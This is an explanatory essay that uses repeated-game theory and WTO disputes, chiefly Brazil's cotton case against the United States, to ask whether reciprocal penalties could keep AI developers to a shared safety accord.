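# Can Trade-Style Penalties Keep AI Developers to a Shared Safety Accord?

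## How agreements are kept when no one can enforce them

No police force enforces international trade agreements, and no court can seize the customs revenue of a government that breaks its promises. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the rules for most world trade. *Is the WTO Passé?* (Bagwell, Bown and Staiger, 2016) reports that members of the WTO and its predecessor nevertheless cut their average tariff on industrial goods to below 4 percent over nearly seventy years.

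When no one can enforce an agreement, economists usually explain compliance by what governments expect to happen next. In a paper on trade agreements and lobbying, Buzard describes the standard assumption that, without strong outside enforcement, governments are kept to an agreement by promises of future cooperation or, equivalently, of future punishment for anyone who exploits a partner. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach (conduct that breaks a rule the party has accepted).

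Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem. An accord is an agreement among them, with or without governments, to follow common safety rules or limits on speed. Because they work in several countries and no single authority governs them all, an accord would have to rely largely on reciprocity, with each developer restraining itself as long as the others do and withdrawing that restraint if another breaks the agreement.

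### Why a country raises tariffs and a developer cuts corners

A tariff is a tax on imports. It makes goods more expensive for the country's own buyers, but a large country can shift part of the cost to foreign sellers. If it taxes foreign steel, its buyers order less, and foreign mills that depend on those buyers lower their prices to keep some sales. The country then pays foreigners less per tonne, and its treasury keeps the tariff revenue. Up to a certain rate, this gain exceeds the loss from higher domestic prices and reduced trade. Every large country has the same incentive, but if all of them act on it, the price gains tend to cancel out while the loss of trade remains. A small country cannot change world prices, so it gains nothing this way. Bagwell and colleagues call this account the terms-of-trade theory. They also survey rival accounts, such as the idea that governments sign trade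 agreements to commit themselves to resisting domestic lobbies, but find growing evidence that the terms-of-trade motive is central.

In *Falling Dominoes?*, Bonadio, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2026) estimate how strongly countries are tempted to set tariffs in their own interest. In their model, China's welfare rises by 2.09 percent if it alone sets the tariff that suits it best, and falls by 2.91 percent if every country does so. For the European Union, the gain is 3.09 percent and the loss is 4.19 percent. These figures depend on how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. With easier switching, China's gain shrinks to 0.52 percent and its loss to 0.74 percent, but the ratio of gain to loss hardly changes.

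In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, give an early account of the parallel problem in AI. They note that testing a system, studying its social effects and delaying its release all take time and money that a company could spend on finishing first. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, so the rivals cut too. Everyone ends up in roughly the original order, with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem: all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. A later model of AI racing, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), still cites the paper.

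Drug makers also profit from speed, yet safety has not collapsed across their industry. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make it expensive for firms to sell unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and because much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. Their argument also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They admit that it may not; in many markets, later entrants do better.

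Both situations fit a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, each party receives 3 if both show restraint (C) and 1 if both breach (P). If only one breaches and goes undetected, it receives 5 (T) and the other receives 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the party on the left.

| | Other party shows restraint | Other party breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Party shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
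| **Party breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other party shows restraint, a party gets 5 by breaching and 3 by also showing restraint. If the other party breaches, it gets 1 by breaching and 0 by showing restraint. In a single round, both therefore breach and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Restraint means low tariffs for a country and adequate safety work for a developer. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the Askell paper, stresses that developers who cooperate in this sense still compete.

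Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation likelier. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table above.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each developer expects the other to reciprocate | Payoffs stay the same; the expected chance of restraint rises |
| Shared Upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | The 3 rises |
| Low Exposure | Unreturned restraint costs less | The 0 rises |
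| Low Advantage | Breaching against a careful rival gains less | The 5 falls |
| Shared Downside | Mutual breach is worse | The 1 falls |

OpenAI illustrates Low Advantage with USB connectors. A maker who departs from the standard gains little because the product no longer fits most devices. Its example of Low Exposure is the European rule on lead-free solder. A manufacturer who complied had little to fear from competitors who did not, because those competitors could not sell in the EU.

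### When restraint pays

When parties deal with each other repeatedly, a party that breaches today can be worse off later. Let d be the weight a party gives to the next period compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period counts as 0.9 now, and a payoff of 1 the period after counts as 0.81. A low d can reflect impatience or doubt that there will be a next period.

Suppose the other party answers a breach after L periods, and the answer is permanent mutual breach. A party that keeps to the agreement receives C in every period:

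C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)

A party that breaches receives T for L periods and P for ever after:

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d)

Restraint pays when the upper sum is at least as large as the lower one. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives

C ≥ T − d^L × (T − P)

and rearranging gives

d^L ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

The numerator is the gain per period from an unanswered breach, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from a successful breach to mutual breach. With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

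| Periods before the answer (L) | Smallest d at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A party keeps the agreement only if it values the period in which punishment arrives at least half as much as the present. A party that values each period at 0.9 times the one before (d = 0.9) keeps the agreement if punishment comes after six periods, but breaks it if an equally harsh punishment takes seven.

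The same mathematics describes price-fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows that two identical firms can hold prices up without any explicit agreement if d is at least 0.50, and that slower price adjustment raises the threshold exactly as in the table. With three firms the threshold rises to 0.67, because each firm has a smaller market share to lose and can gain a larger one by undercutting the others. That figure assumes the cheapest seller takes all the customers, so it does not carry over to AI, but a larger group of developers may also be harder to hold together.

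For tariffs, Bonadio and colleagues apply the same formula and find that China needs a d of at least 0.425 and the European Union 0.433. One period is the time other countries take to react. If they take 15 months, the average length of a WTO dispute, China needs a yearly weight of about 0.50. If they take three months, it needs only about 0.03. Economists commonly assume a yearly weight of 0.96, which would make open trade very easy to sustain. But politicians worried about re-election may give the future less weight, and one estimate that allows for people's limited grasp of the future puts the yearly weight at 0.5, which leaves China almost no margin if others take 15 months to react.

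Laboratory evidence supports the view that slower responses weaken cooperation. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students for prisoner's dilemmas lasting 60 seconds, with a new partner each time. When players could switch at any moment and saw the other's move at once, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent in most versions of the game. When the minute was divided into eight steps, the rate was less than half that, and with a single choice per minute it was close to zero. In further sessions with between two and 60 steps, cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the steps grew longer. The stakes and the length of the game stayed the same, so the speed of response explains the difference. The setting was simpler than any real agreement, since the students could see every breach perfectly.

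Three of the five factors, Shared Upside, Low Advantage and Shared Downside, lower the formula's threshold for d. The other two, High Trust and Low Exposure, do not appear in the formula because its derivation assumes that both parties have already begun with restraint, but they affect whether either party begins that way. Suppose a developer can either breach from the outset or show restraint until the other side breaches, and each side responds to a breach after one period. Restraint is the better choice at d = 0.9 if there is at least a 6 percent chance that the rival is doing the same, and at d = 0.6 if the chance is at least 50 percent. A developer that cares about the future can therefore start with very little trust.

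How long the parties will keep dealing with each other is less certain in AI than in trade. Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

The prisoner's dilemma may also not be the right game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, against 1 each if both are careful. A breach against a careful rival earns 2.4. These payoffs give a threshold of 3.5 in the formula, which no d can reach, because mutual breach is no punishment for players who prefer it. But they leave out the accumulated risk of disaster. When that risk is counted, two careful players earn 59 each over the whole race, while two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual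 care is better if the risk exceeds about 13 percent.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns nations rather than companies, goes further and argues that the overall incentives favour cooperation once leaders understand the risks of a race. The effect of threatening punishment therefore depends on how large the parties think the danger of catastrophe is. The threat deters developers whose estimates fall in the middle. Those who think the danger is small may not fear mutual breach, and those who think it is very large may not be tempted to breach at all. Trade theory has a similar exception. Bagwell and colleagues note that a sufficiently big country can "win the tariff war" and be better off than under free trade.

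### How long a punishment must last

In theory, punishment need not be permanent to deter a breach. Suppose the other party responds one period after a breach by breaching for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to restraint. The violator gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once, then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each period of mutual breach, discounted by d for each period of delay. At d = 0.9, one period of punishment takes away 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is less than the gain, so the breach is still worthwhile. Two periods take away 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, which is more than the gain, so the violator ends up worse off.

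Bonadio and colleagues find the same pattern in their tariff model. When punishment lasts only one or two periods, the average country needs a discount factor (d) of around 0.75 to keep to free trade, compared with about 0.40 if punishment is permanent. About four periods of punishment work nearly as well as permanent punishment.

The longer a punishment is delayed, the longer it must last to deter a violation. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, a punishment that starts after four periods must last eight periods, and one that starts after twelve cannot deter a violation at any length.

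There are good reasons to prefer the shortest punishment that works, because punishment also hurts the punisher and sometimes falls on the innocent when parties can mistake bad luck for a breach. Askell and colleagues make the related point that forgiveness can stop an error or a misreading from setting off a spiral of distrust. Many real institutions use graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the breach. By the arithmetic above, a mild first penalty will not stop a party that expects a large gain from a single breach, but it can work where one breach gains little and the party expects the next penalty to be worse.

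### What a threat needs

Trade-style penalties work only under four conditions: the rule is clear enough to show what counts as a breach, others see the breach, the penalty hurts the violator, and someone is willing to impose it even though doing so also harms them. Trade disputes, environmental treaties, shared irrigation systems, industry safety schemes and AI developers' own pledges all test these conditions.

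Tariff rules are unusually clear. By 2012 the United States had accepted a legal ceiling on its tariff for every product, at an average of 3.5 percent, and anyone can compare the rates it charges with those ceilings. A promise to develop AI responsibly includes no such number. Askell and colleagues warn that there may be no "bright line" between keeping an agreement and breaking it. Companies that collude on prices have the same problem when their products differ. Ivaldi and colleagues ask, for example, whether a Christmas promotion would fall within the spirit of a collusive understanding.

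Parties use verification to check whether the others are keeping the rules. Importers encounter a new tariff at the border, but a developer can shorten its safety tests without anyone outside the company knowing. In the formula, L includes the time needed to discover a breach and the time needed to respond. This is why Ivaldi and colleagues say that even detailed information may not help if it arrives after a long delay.

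Penalties can be too small for several reasons. WTO rules limit how far an injured country may retaliate, and *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments* (Lockwood and Zissimos, 2002) shows that free trade can never be reached if retaliation may not exceed the tariffs of the country that deviated first. Penalties also shrink when fewer countries are targeted. In the model of Bonadio and colleagues, China loses 2.91 percent if its breach sets off a general tariff war, but only 0.30 percent if the others raise tariffs against China alone. Punishing only the guilty country looks fairer and spares the bystanders, but China must then be much more patient to be deterred, with its threshold for d rising from 0.425 to 0.874. Innovation can also weaken penalties, because a firm that has pulled well ahead of its rivals has less to fear from them.

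According to Ivaldi and colleagues, a threat of retaliation deters a breach only if the firms would find it in their best interest to retaliate once the breach has occurred. A large country that retaliates with tariffs recovers part of the cost through better import prices. In the payoff table, too, answering a breach with a breach brings 1, while tolerating it brings 0. But both parties would do better still by returning to cooperation, which brings 3 each, and a violator who expects to be forgiven has little reason to hold back. This problem is probably harder for AI developers than for trading countries, because a developer that retaliates by withdrawing its own restraint has to do the dangerous thing itself. A worse outcome from mutual breach should make a rival fear it more, but also makes the rival less likely to believe that anyone would choose it.

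## Brazil's cotton case against the United States: how a trade penalty is set

In September 2002 Brazil complained to the WTO that American subsidies were pushing down the world price of cotton. The dispute, numbered DS267, ended twelve years later. By then the WTO had authorized Brazil to retaliate, and the United States had agreed to pay about $800 million into a Brazilian cotton fund so that Brazil would not do so. Few disputes have gone through so many stages of the WTO's procedure, and this one shows how the size of a trade penalty is set and how long the process takes.

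The United States is the world's largest cotton exporter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*, American cotton subsidies averaged $3.4 billion a year between 2000 and 2010, on crops worth $4.3 billion. Marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments topped up farmers' incomes whenever the cotton price fell below a set level, so farmers had little reason to plant less when prices were low. Step 2 payments compensated exporters and American mills for buying more expensive US cotton. The GSM-102 programme guaranteed loans to foreign buyers of American crops, for fees too low to cover the government's losses.

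WTO law distinguishes prohibited subsidies, which are unlawful in themselves, from actionable subsidies, which are unlawful only if they harm another member. Payments that depend on exporting are the standard example of a prohibited subsidy. The judges in the cotton case classed the loan guarantees and Step 2 as prohibited and the price-linked payments to farmers as actionable.

### Seven years from complaint to penalty

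The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* is the treaty that lays down each step and its time limit.

| Step | Time the treaty allows | Cotton case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 60 days | Request on 27 September 2002; talks fail by January 2003 |
| Panel | 9 months to a decision, or 12 with an appeal | 18 March 2003 to 8 September 2004 |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | 18 October 2004 to 3 March 2005 |
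| Time to comply | As a guideline, up to 15 months | Deadlines of 1 July and 21 September 2005 |
| Review of compliance | 90 days, then any appeal | 28 September 2006 to 2 June 2008 |
| Arbitration over the penalty | 60 days after the deadline to comply | Awards on 31 August 2009 |
| Permission to retaliate | 30 days after the deadline, if nobody disputes the size | 19 November 2009 |

A complaint begins with confidential talks. If they fail, the complaining country can ask for a panel, normally three independent experts, to judge whether the other country has broken the rules. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel in February 2003, but a country can do this only once. After that, the Dispute Settlement Body, made up of all members, must set up the panel unless every member agrees not to. The same rule applies to adopting rulings and authorizing retaliation, so the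 losing country cannot block either one unless every other member, including the winning country, agrees.

The panel ruled for Brazil on most points, and the Appellate Body upheld most of the ruling in March 2005. A losing country gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its law. The United States had until 1 July 2005 to withdraw the prohibited subsidies and until 21 September to deal with the other subsidies.

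The United States met neither deadline in full. Within days of the July deadline, and again in October, Brazil asked for the right to retaliate. The United States disputed the amounts, which sent both requests to arbitration. The two governments then suspended the arbitration, probably to give Congress and the world trade talks under way a chance to settle the matter. Congress repealed Step 2, effective August 2006. The administration had also raised the fees for loan guarantees, but Brazil considered the changes inadequate and asked for a new panel to check compliance. That panel and the Appellate Body again found against the United States, and the arbitration resumed in August 2008.

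Brazil received permission to retaliate seven years and two months after its complaint, and more than four years after the first deadline. In the tariff model of Bonadio and colleagues, a delay that long would raise the yearly weight China must give the future to about 0.89, from about 0.50 for a 15-month delay. Even that figure is based on the eventual punishment being a permanent tariff war with everyone, which WTO rules do not permit.

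### The arbitrators' sum

The trade penalty is a suspension of concessions, in which an injured country withdraws market access it had granted, usually by raising tariffs. Article 22.4 of the treaty usually limits this retaliation by requiring it to be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the harm that the breach does to the complaining country's benefits under the agreement. This limit is called the rule of equivalence. Arbitrators typically estimate the value of the exports the country has lost, and it may then block imports of the same value.

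The cotton award rested on slightly different wording in the WTO's subsidy agreement, which allows "appropriate" countermeasures against prohibited subsidies and "commensurate" ones against actionable subsidies (Grossman and Sykes, *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*, 2011). The arbitrators read both terms as looser than equivalence but still tied them to the harm Brazil itself had suffered.

For the actionable subsidies, they used a simulation of the world cotton market in the 2005 season. Without the American payments, they found, the world price would have been 9.38 cents per pound higher. Growers outside the United States had therefore lost $2,384 million on the cotton they did sell, plus $521 million on cotton they would have grown at the higher price. Brazil produced just under 5.1 percent of the cotton grown outside the United States, so the arbitrators awarded it that share of the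 total:

$2,905 million × 0.0507 = $147.3 million a year

This amount was fixed. Brazil had asked for $1,037 million, and the United States had put the harm to Brazil at about $30 million.

The part of the penalty for the loan guarantees changes each year with the use of the programme. For fiscal year 2006 the arbitrators added three items: $25.3 million for the value of the cheap credit, $41.3 million for extra American sales to creditworthy buyers, and $80.8 million for sales to buyers who could not otherwise have borrowed. Each figure covered only Brazil's share, and together they came to $147.4 million, which is close to the award for the cotton payments only by coincidence. When Brazil applied the formula to 2008 data, the total nearly tripled.

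| Millions of dollars | Arbitrators' example (2006 data) | Brazil's plan for 2010 (2008 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton payments (fixed) | 147.3 | 147.3 |
| Loan guarantees (variable) | 147.4 | 682.0 |
| Total | 294.7 | 829.3 |

The award was calculated to a tenth of a million dollars, but it was less exact than that because it depended partly on a disputed assumption about how foreign growers respond to price changes. The United States wanted the model to assume that they adjust fully, which would have reduced the estimated harm. Brazil wanted slower adjustment, and the arbitrators accepted that because the United States had not proved it wrong. Grossman and Sykes also object to part of the $521 million, arguing that land and labour not used for cotton went into something else, so their full value was not lost.

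The award also counts only growers. In the simplest version of the model that Grossman and Sykes use, a country's loss from a lower world price is

(cotton it grows − cotton it uses) × fall in price

If a country grows 100 bales, uses 70 and sees the price fall by $10 a bale, its growers lose $1,000 but its mills save $700, so the country as a whole loses $300. By that net measure, the arbitrators' method overstates the damage to any country with a textile industry.

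The decision to count only Brazil's share had a much larger effect in the other direction, lowering the penalty. The subsidies cost foreign growers $2.9 billion a year, and the penalty covered a twentieth of that. In an earlier dispute over American tax breaks for exporters, arbitrators had let the European side retaliate for the full value of the subsidy, but the cotton arbitrators declined to do the same. Critics had pointed out that if every injured country could claim for the whole world's losses, the combined retaliation could far exceed the harm. But if each country can claim only for its own losses and only one sues, most of the harm goes unpenalized. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, which also depend on cotton, pressed for an end to the subsidies in trade negotiations but did not bring a case.

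The arbitrators also rejected Brazil's claim for $350 million for Step 2 payments that the United States had made after the July 2005 deadline. Congress had since repealed the programme, so they held that there was nothing left to retaliate against. WTO rules allow retaliation only while a breach continues. Grossman and Sykes report that trade lawyers call the result the "three-year free pass". In the payoff table of the previous section, a party that breaches for a few periods and stops just before the penalty arrives receives 5 in each of those periods and 3 from then on. That beats a steady 3 for any value of d, so even a very patient party does better by breaching. If governments mostly keep the rules anyway, they must have other reasons too, such as their reputation with future negotiating partners.

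### Retaliating with patents

Higher tariffs on American goods would also hurt Brazilian factories that relied on American machinery and parts, so Brazil asked for cross-retaliation, which means answering a breach in one area of trade by suspending obligations in another. It wanted to suspend its obligations on American patents, copyrights and services.

Under Article 22.3, a country must first try to retaliate in the same sector as the violation, and all goods count as one sector. If that is not "practicable or effective", it may retaliate in other sectors under the same agreement. Only if that also fails, and the circumstances are serious, may it retaliate under a different agreement, such as the one on intellectual property.

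To apply this test, the arbitrators asked how much American trade Brazil could block without hurting itself too much. Brazil imported $18.7 billion of American goods a year. The arbitrators set aside machinery, parts and other inputs, along with books and car parts. Of the remaining consumer goods, they counted only those for which the United States supplied less than 20 percent of Brazil's imports, since buyers could easily find other suppliers. These goods came to $409.7 million in 2007. As Raja (2009) reported in *Brazil can retaliate to tune of $294.7 million against US, says WTO*, the arbitrators found that Brazil could not plausibly claim to need cross-retaliation while its award stayed below this threshold. Above it, Brazil could retaliate through patents and copyrights for the excess.

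The threshold rises and falls with Brazil's total imports from the United States. By Brazil's calculation it had reached $561 million for the 2010 retaliation, which left

$829.3 million − $561 million = $268.3 million

for cross-retaliation. In March 2010 Brazil published a list of goods for higher tariffs and, a week later, a list of intellectual property that it might stop protecting. It included patents on medicines, chemicals and biotechnology, and copyrights in music and film.

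A threat to suspend patents is easier to believe than a threat to raise tariffs, because tariffs raise prices for a country's own buyers, while suspending a drug patent can let local firms sell the drug for less. Suspending patents also affects industries that have nothing to do with cotton but have considerable influence in Washington. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers were among the groups that urged the US government to do everything possible to avoid Brazil's retaliation.

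### Paying to avoid retaliation

The two governments reached a provisional deal in April 2010, shortly before the tariffs were due to start. The United States promished a new Brazilian Cotton Institute $147.3 million a year, equal to the fixed part of the award. The institute could spend the money on pest control, equipment and training, but not on direct subsidies to growers. The United States also agreed to tighten the loan guarantees in stages, with fees that rose automatically if use of the programme passed set limits. In return, Brazil held back its retaliation until Congress passed its next farm law. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) noted that the fund could also support cotton growers in sub-Saharan Africa and other developing countries, and took this as recognition that the subsidies had injured countries that never sued.

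Some members of Congress objected to paying foreign growers so that domestic growers could keep their subsidies. In June 2011 the House of Representatives voted 223 to 197 to stop the payments, but the final law left them in place. The payments stopped in October 2013, when the agriculture secretary said the government had lost the authority to make them. The Congressional Research Service estimates that Brazil had received nearly $496 million by then.

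Brazil took up its case again, and on 1 October 2014 the two governments settled. The United States paid a final $300 million and accepted stricter terms for its loan guarantees. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge American cotton support before October 2018. The settlement text, published by the US Trade Representative's office as *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014), expressly leaves open whether the United States had complied with the rulings.

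The United States paid about $796 million in all, slightly less than the $829.3 million of trade that Brazil could have retaliated against in 2010 alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because blocking a dollar of exports costs the exporter only the profit on it. Brazil's entitlement had also shrunk since 2010, after the United States barred Brazilian banks from the guarantees.

Observers disagreed about who had won. The farm-policy group IATP described the settlement as Brazil's unconditional surrender. Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* argues that the payments bought the United States a right to keep breaking the rules, and stresses that the WTO has no public prosecutor who could have objected on behalf of other countries. But Congress did change American policy. Its 2014 farm law removed cotton from the price support programmes that other major crops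 kept, and gave growers a form of insurance to which they had to contribute. The Congressional Research Service reports the judgement that growers would have been unlikely to lose their protection against several bad years in a row without the WTO case. The threat of retaliation changed American law considerably, but this took nine years from the first deadline, and for much of that time the United States paid Brazil instead of complying.

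### Steel, beef and bananas

The United States gave way much faster over steel. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many steel imports, intended to last three years. The European Union and several other exporters complained, and the Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The EU was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods the following month, including products from states that mattered in the coming presidential election. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December.

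The steel case differed from cotton in several ways. The threatened retaliation was more than twice as large and would have begun within weeks of the ruling, because the WTO's rules on emergency tariffs let exporters retaliate without the usual period for compliance and arbitration. Bush could also end the steel tariffs alone, whereas only Congress could rewrite the cotton programmes. American manufacturers who bought steel also wanted the tariffs gone, so the threat was not the only pressure to end them. The United States still had 21 months of protection without facing any WTO penalty.

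Retaliation failed to change European policy on beef. In the 1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor in WTO disputes, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO ruled that the Community had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The Community kept the ban, and in July 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of trade a year, their estimate of lost American beef exports. The United States imposed 100 percent duties on European goods such as Roquefort cheese. It dropped the duties in 2011, after the EU had agreed to admit more beef from untreated cattle, but the ban is still in force.

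The penalty was small relative to the European economy, and it fell on cheese makers and other exporters who had no say over the ban. European consumers distrusted the hormones, so governments would have lost more support at home by lifting the ban than they did from the duties. This outcome was possible because equivalence tied the size of the penalty to American ranchers' losses, not to how much Europeans valued the ban.

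For a small country, even a right to retaliate may be of little use. In a dispute over European import rules for bananas, the United States won the right in 1999 to retaliate against $191.4 million of trade a year, and Ecuador won the right in 2000 to retaliate against $201.6 million. The United States used its right, but Ecuador never did, although it was the first country to receive permission for cross-retaliation. Ecuador bought too little from Europe for its tariffs to matter there, and its own firms needed many of the goods it imported. Suspending European copyrights and patents would have worked only if local companies could profit from them, and it could have damaged Ecuador's goodwill with a much larger partner. Even Brazil faced that danger during the cotton dispute, when some observers speculated that the United States might answer retaliation by withdrawing trade privileges on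 more than $2.5 billion of Brazilian goods.

### A price for breach, or pressure to comply

These outcomes bear on a long dispute about what the penalty is for. In a 2002 article on the economics of WTO dispute settlement, Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes interpret it as a price for breaking a trade commitment. They borrow from contract law the idea of efficient breach, which lets a party break a promise if it compensates the other side. Suppose a tariff is worth $100 million to the country that keeps it and costs a second country $60 million. If the first country pays the second $60 million, it is still $40 million better off and the second is no worse off. If the tariff is worth only $40 million, the first country will drop it rather than pay. A penalty equal to the harm therefore stops only the breaches that destroy more value than they create.

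The rival view is that the penalty exists to make countries comply, so it must exceed what the violator gains, which is $100 million in the first example. Grossman and Sykes point out that this view sets a minimum for the penalty but no clear maximum, although heavier penalties do more damage when a ruling is wrong and are useless if no country is willing to impose them.

The treaty contains support both for the view that retaliation is a price for breaking the rules and for the view that it is meant to force compliance. Equivalence is the strongest evidence for a price, because a rule designed to force compliance would be based on the violator's gain. When Brazil asked for heavier retaliation to induce compliance, the arbitrators answered that the text gave them no power to add anything for that purpose. But Article 3.7 makes withdrawal of the offending measure the usual first objective,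 and Article 22.1 describes compensation and retaliation as temporary and states that neither "is preferred to full implementation". Under Article 22.8, the Dispute Settlement Body keeps watching a case even after a country has paid compensation or suffered retaliation, which would be unusual if the country had bought the right to continue the violation.

Legal scholars have not settled what retaliation is for. Tijmes's review of WTO rulings, *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that judges treat compliance as the general purpose of retaliation but give more weight to restoring the balance between the parties when they set its level. Spamann's *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* disputes that retaliation restores that balance. According to *Why compensation cannot replace trade retaliation* (2009), the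 treaty does not make clear whether retaliation should rebalance, coerce or punish.

The beef dispute and the payments to Brazil look like countries paying to continue a breach, while the end of the steel tariffs looks like pressure that worked. But the cotton case doesn't fit the price theory well. An efficient price would have made the United States pay for the harm to everyone, but it paid only for Brazil's share, a twentieth of the total, and nothing for the years before the penalty. Tariffs are also inefficient as payment, because they cost the violator more than they bring the injured party. The 2010 deal avoided that waste by using cash, but the treaty makes compensation voluntary. The compliance theory doesn't explain why negotiators who wanted to force countries to comply would choose a penalty that often cannot do it.

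### Why negotiators leave a way out

Governments may have chosen a weak penalty deliberately. They sign trade agreements without knowing which of their industries will later get into trouble. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue that this uncertainty makes escape clauses valuable, which let a country suspend its obligations for a time without leaving the agreement. In their model, using an escape clause must carry a penalty, or governments would use it constantly, but the penalty must be low enough that a government under heavy pressure doesn't abandon the agreement altogether.

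Suppose the payoffs are those in the previous section, a party has d = 0.6, and its partner responds to a breach with permanent mutual breach from the next period on. That punishment lowers the party's payoff by 2 in every later period, a loss worth 3 today. In normal times a breach gains the party only 5 − 3 = 2, so it keeps the agreement. But if a rare crisis at home raises the payoff from breaching to 8 for one period, the gain becomes 5. This exceeds the loss of 3, so the agreement collapses.

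An escape clause with a fee of 2.5, payable to the partner, would preserve cooperation. In the crisis, the party gains 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by using the clause and 5 − 3 = 2 by breaching openly, so it uses the clause and cooperation resumes afterwards. In normal times, using the clause would bring 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the party does not use it. The partner loses 0.5 in the crisis, instead of 3 at once and another 3 from the collapse. Any fee between 2 and 3 works in this example. With a lower fee, the party would use the clause even in normal times, and with a higher one, it would breach openly in the crisis and cooperation would collapse.

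The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards contains an escape clause that permits temporary tariffs against a damaging surge of imports. Bush invoked it for steel, but the judges found that the United States had not met its conditions. Under the price theory, ordinary retaliation serves as a second, informal escape clause. Some AI developers' safety pledges also have escape clauses, which let a developer loosen its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones.

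### A public measure, countable harm and time

WTO procedure deals with measures that anyone can look up. Congress wrote the cotton subsidies into law, and the agriculture department published what it spent on them. Brazil never had to prove that the payments existed, and the yearly formula for its retaliation used the American government's record of loan guarantee applications. Even so, it took a second round of litigation to settle whether the United States had done enough to comply. Anyone who accused an AI developer of quietly shortening its safety tests would first have to establish what the developer had done.

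The procedure also requires putting a dollar value on harm. Even for cotton, which has a world price and decades of trade statistics, estimates of Brazil's annual loss from the payments to farmers ranged from $30 million to more than $1 billion. In the beef dispute, the arbitrators could count lost exports and did not have to value the health risk that Europeans feared. When an AI developer breaks a safety rule, the main harm may be a higher chance of an accident, which has no market price. Most of the people at risk would also be outside the accord, so counting only the complaining party's losses would leave out most of the harm, as it did with cotton.

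Above all, the procedure is slow. For urgent cases, such as those involving perishable goods, the treaty cuts consultations from 60 days to 20 and the panel's target for its report from six months to three, but it does not shorten the deadline for complying with a ruling. Delay is tolerable in the cotton trade because the damage largely stops when the subsidies do. Growers do not recover their past losses, but the world price can rise again within a season or two. A developer that uses the same years to build a more capable system keeps that system when the breach ends, and a penalty that applies only during the breach would come too late to take the gain away.

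## US and Chinese tariffs in 2025 and 2026: reciprocity without a referee

Brazil brought another WTO complaint against the United States in 2026, but this time winning may not help it. The United States had put duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on most Brazilian goods under Section 301, an American law that lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) penalize foreign practices it considers unfair. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), but it cannot block a second. If the panel rules for Brazil, the United States can appeal to a court that has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019, which would keep the ruling from ever taking effect.

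### An appeals court without judges

That court, the Appellate Body, has seven seats and needs at least three judges to function. Every WTO member must agree to each appointment, so any member can block one. The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, in 2016, and has blocked appointments under presidents of both parties since, as Pelc recounts in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, leaving a court that "can no longer function", as McCarthy Tétrault wrote in *The WTO Appellate Body lost its ability to function yesterday* (2019).

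The United States complains that the judges invented obligations that governments had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused.

Before 1995, a trade ruling became binding only if every member accepted it, including the loser, and in the 1980s losers increasingly refused. The WTO's founders tried to fix this by making adoption almost automatic, but they left each member a veto over appointing judges. The WTO treaty also bars members from adopting a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. Without judges, an appeal stays pending indefinitely, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". The deadline for complying never starts, and the winner can never ask for permission to retaliate.

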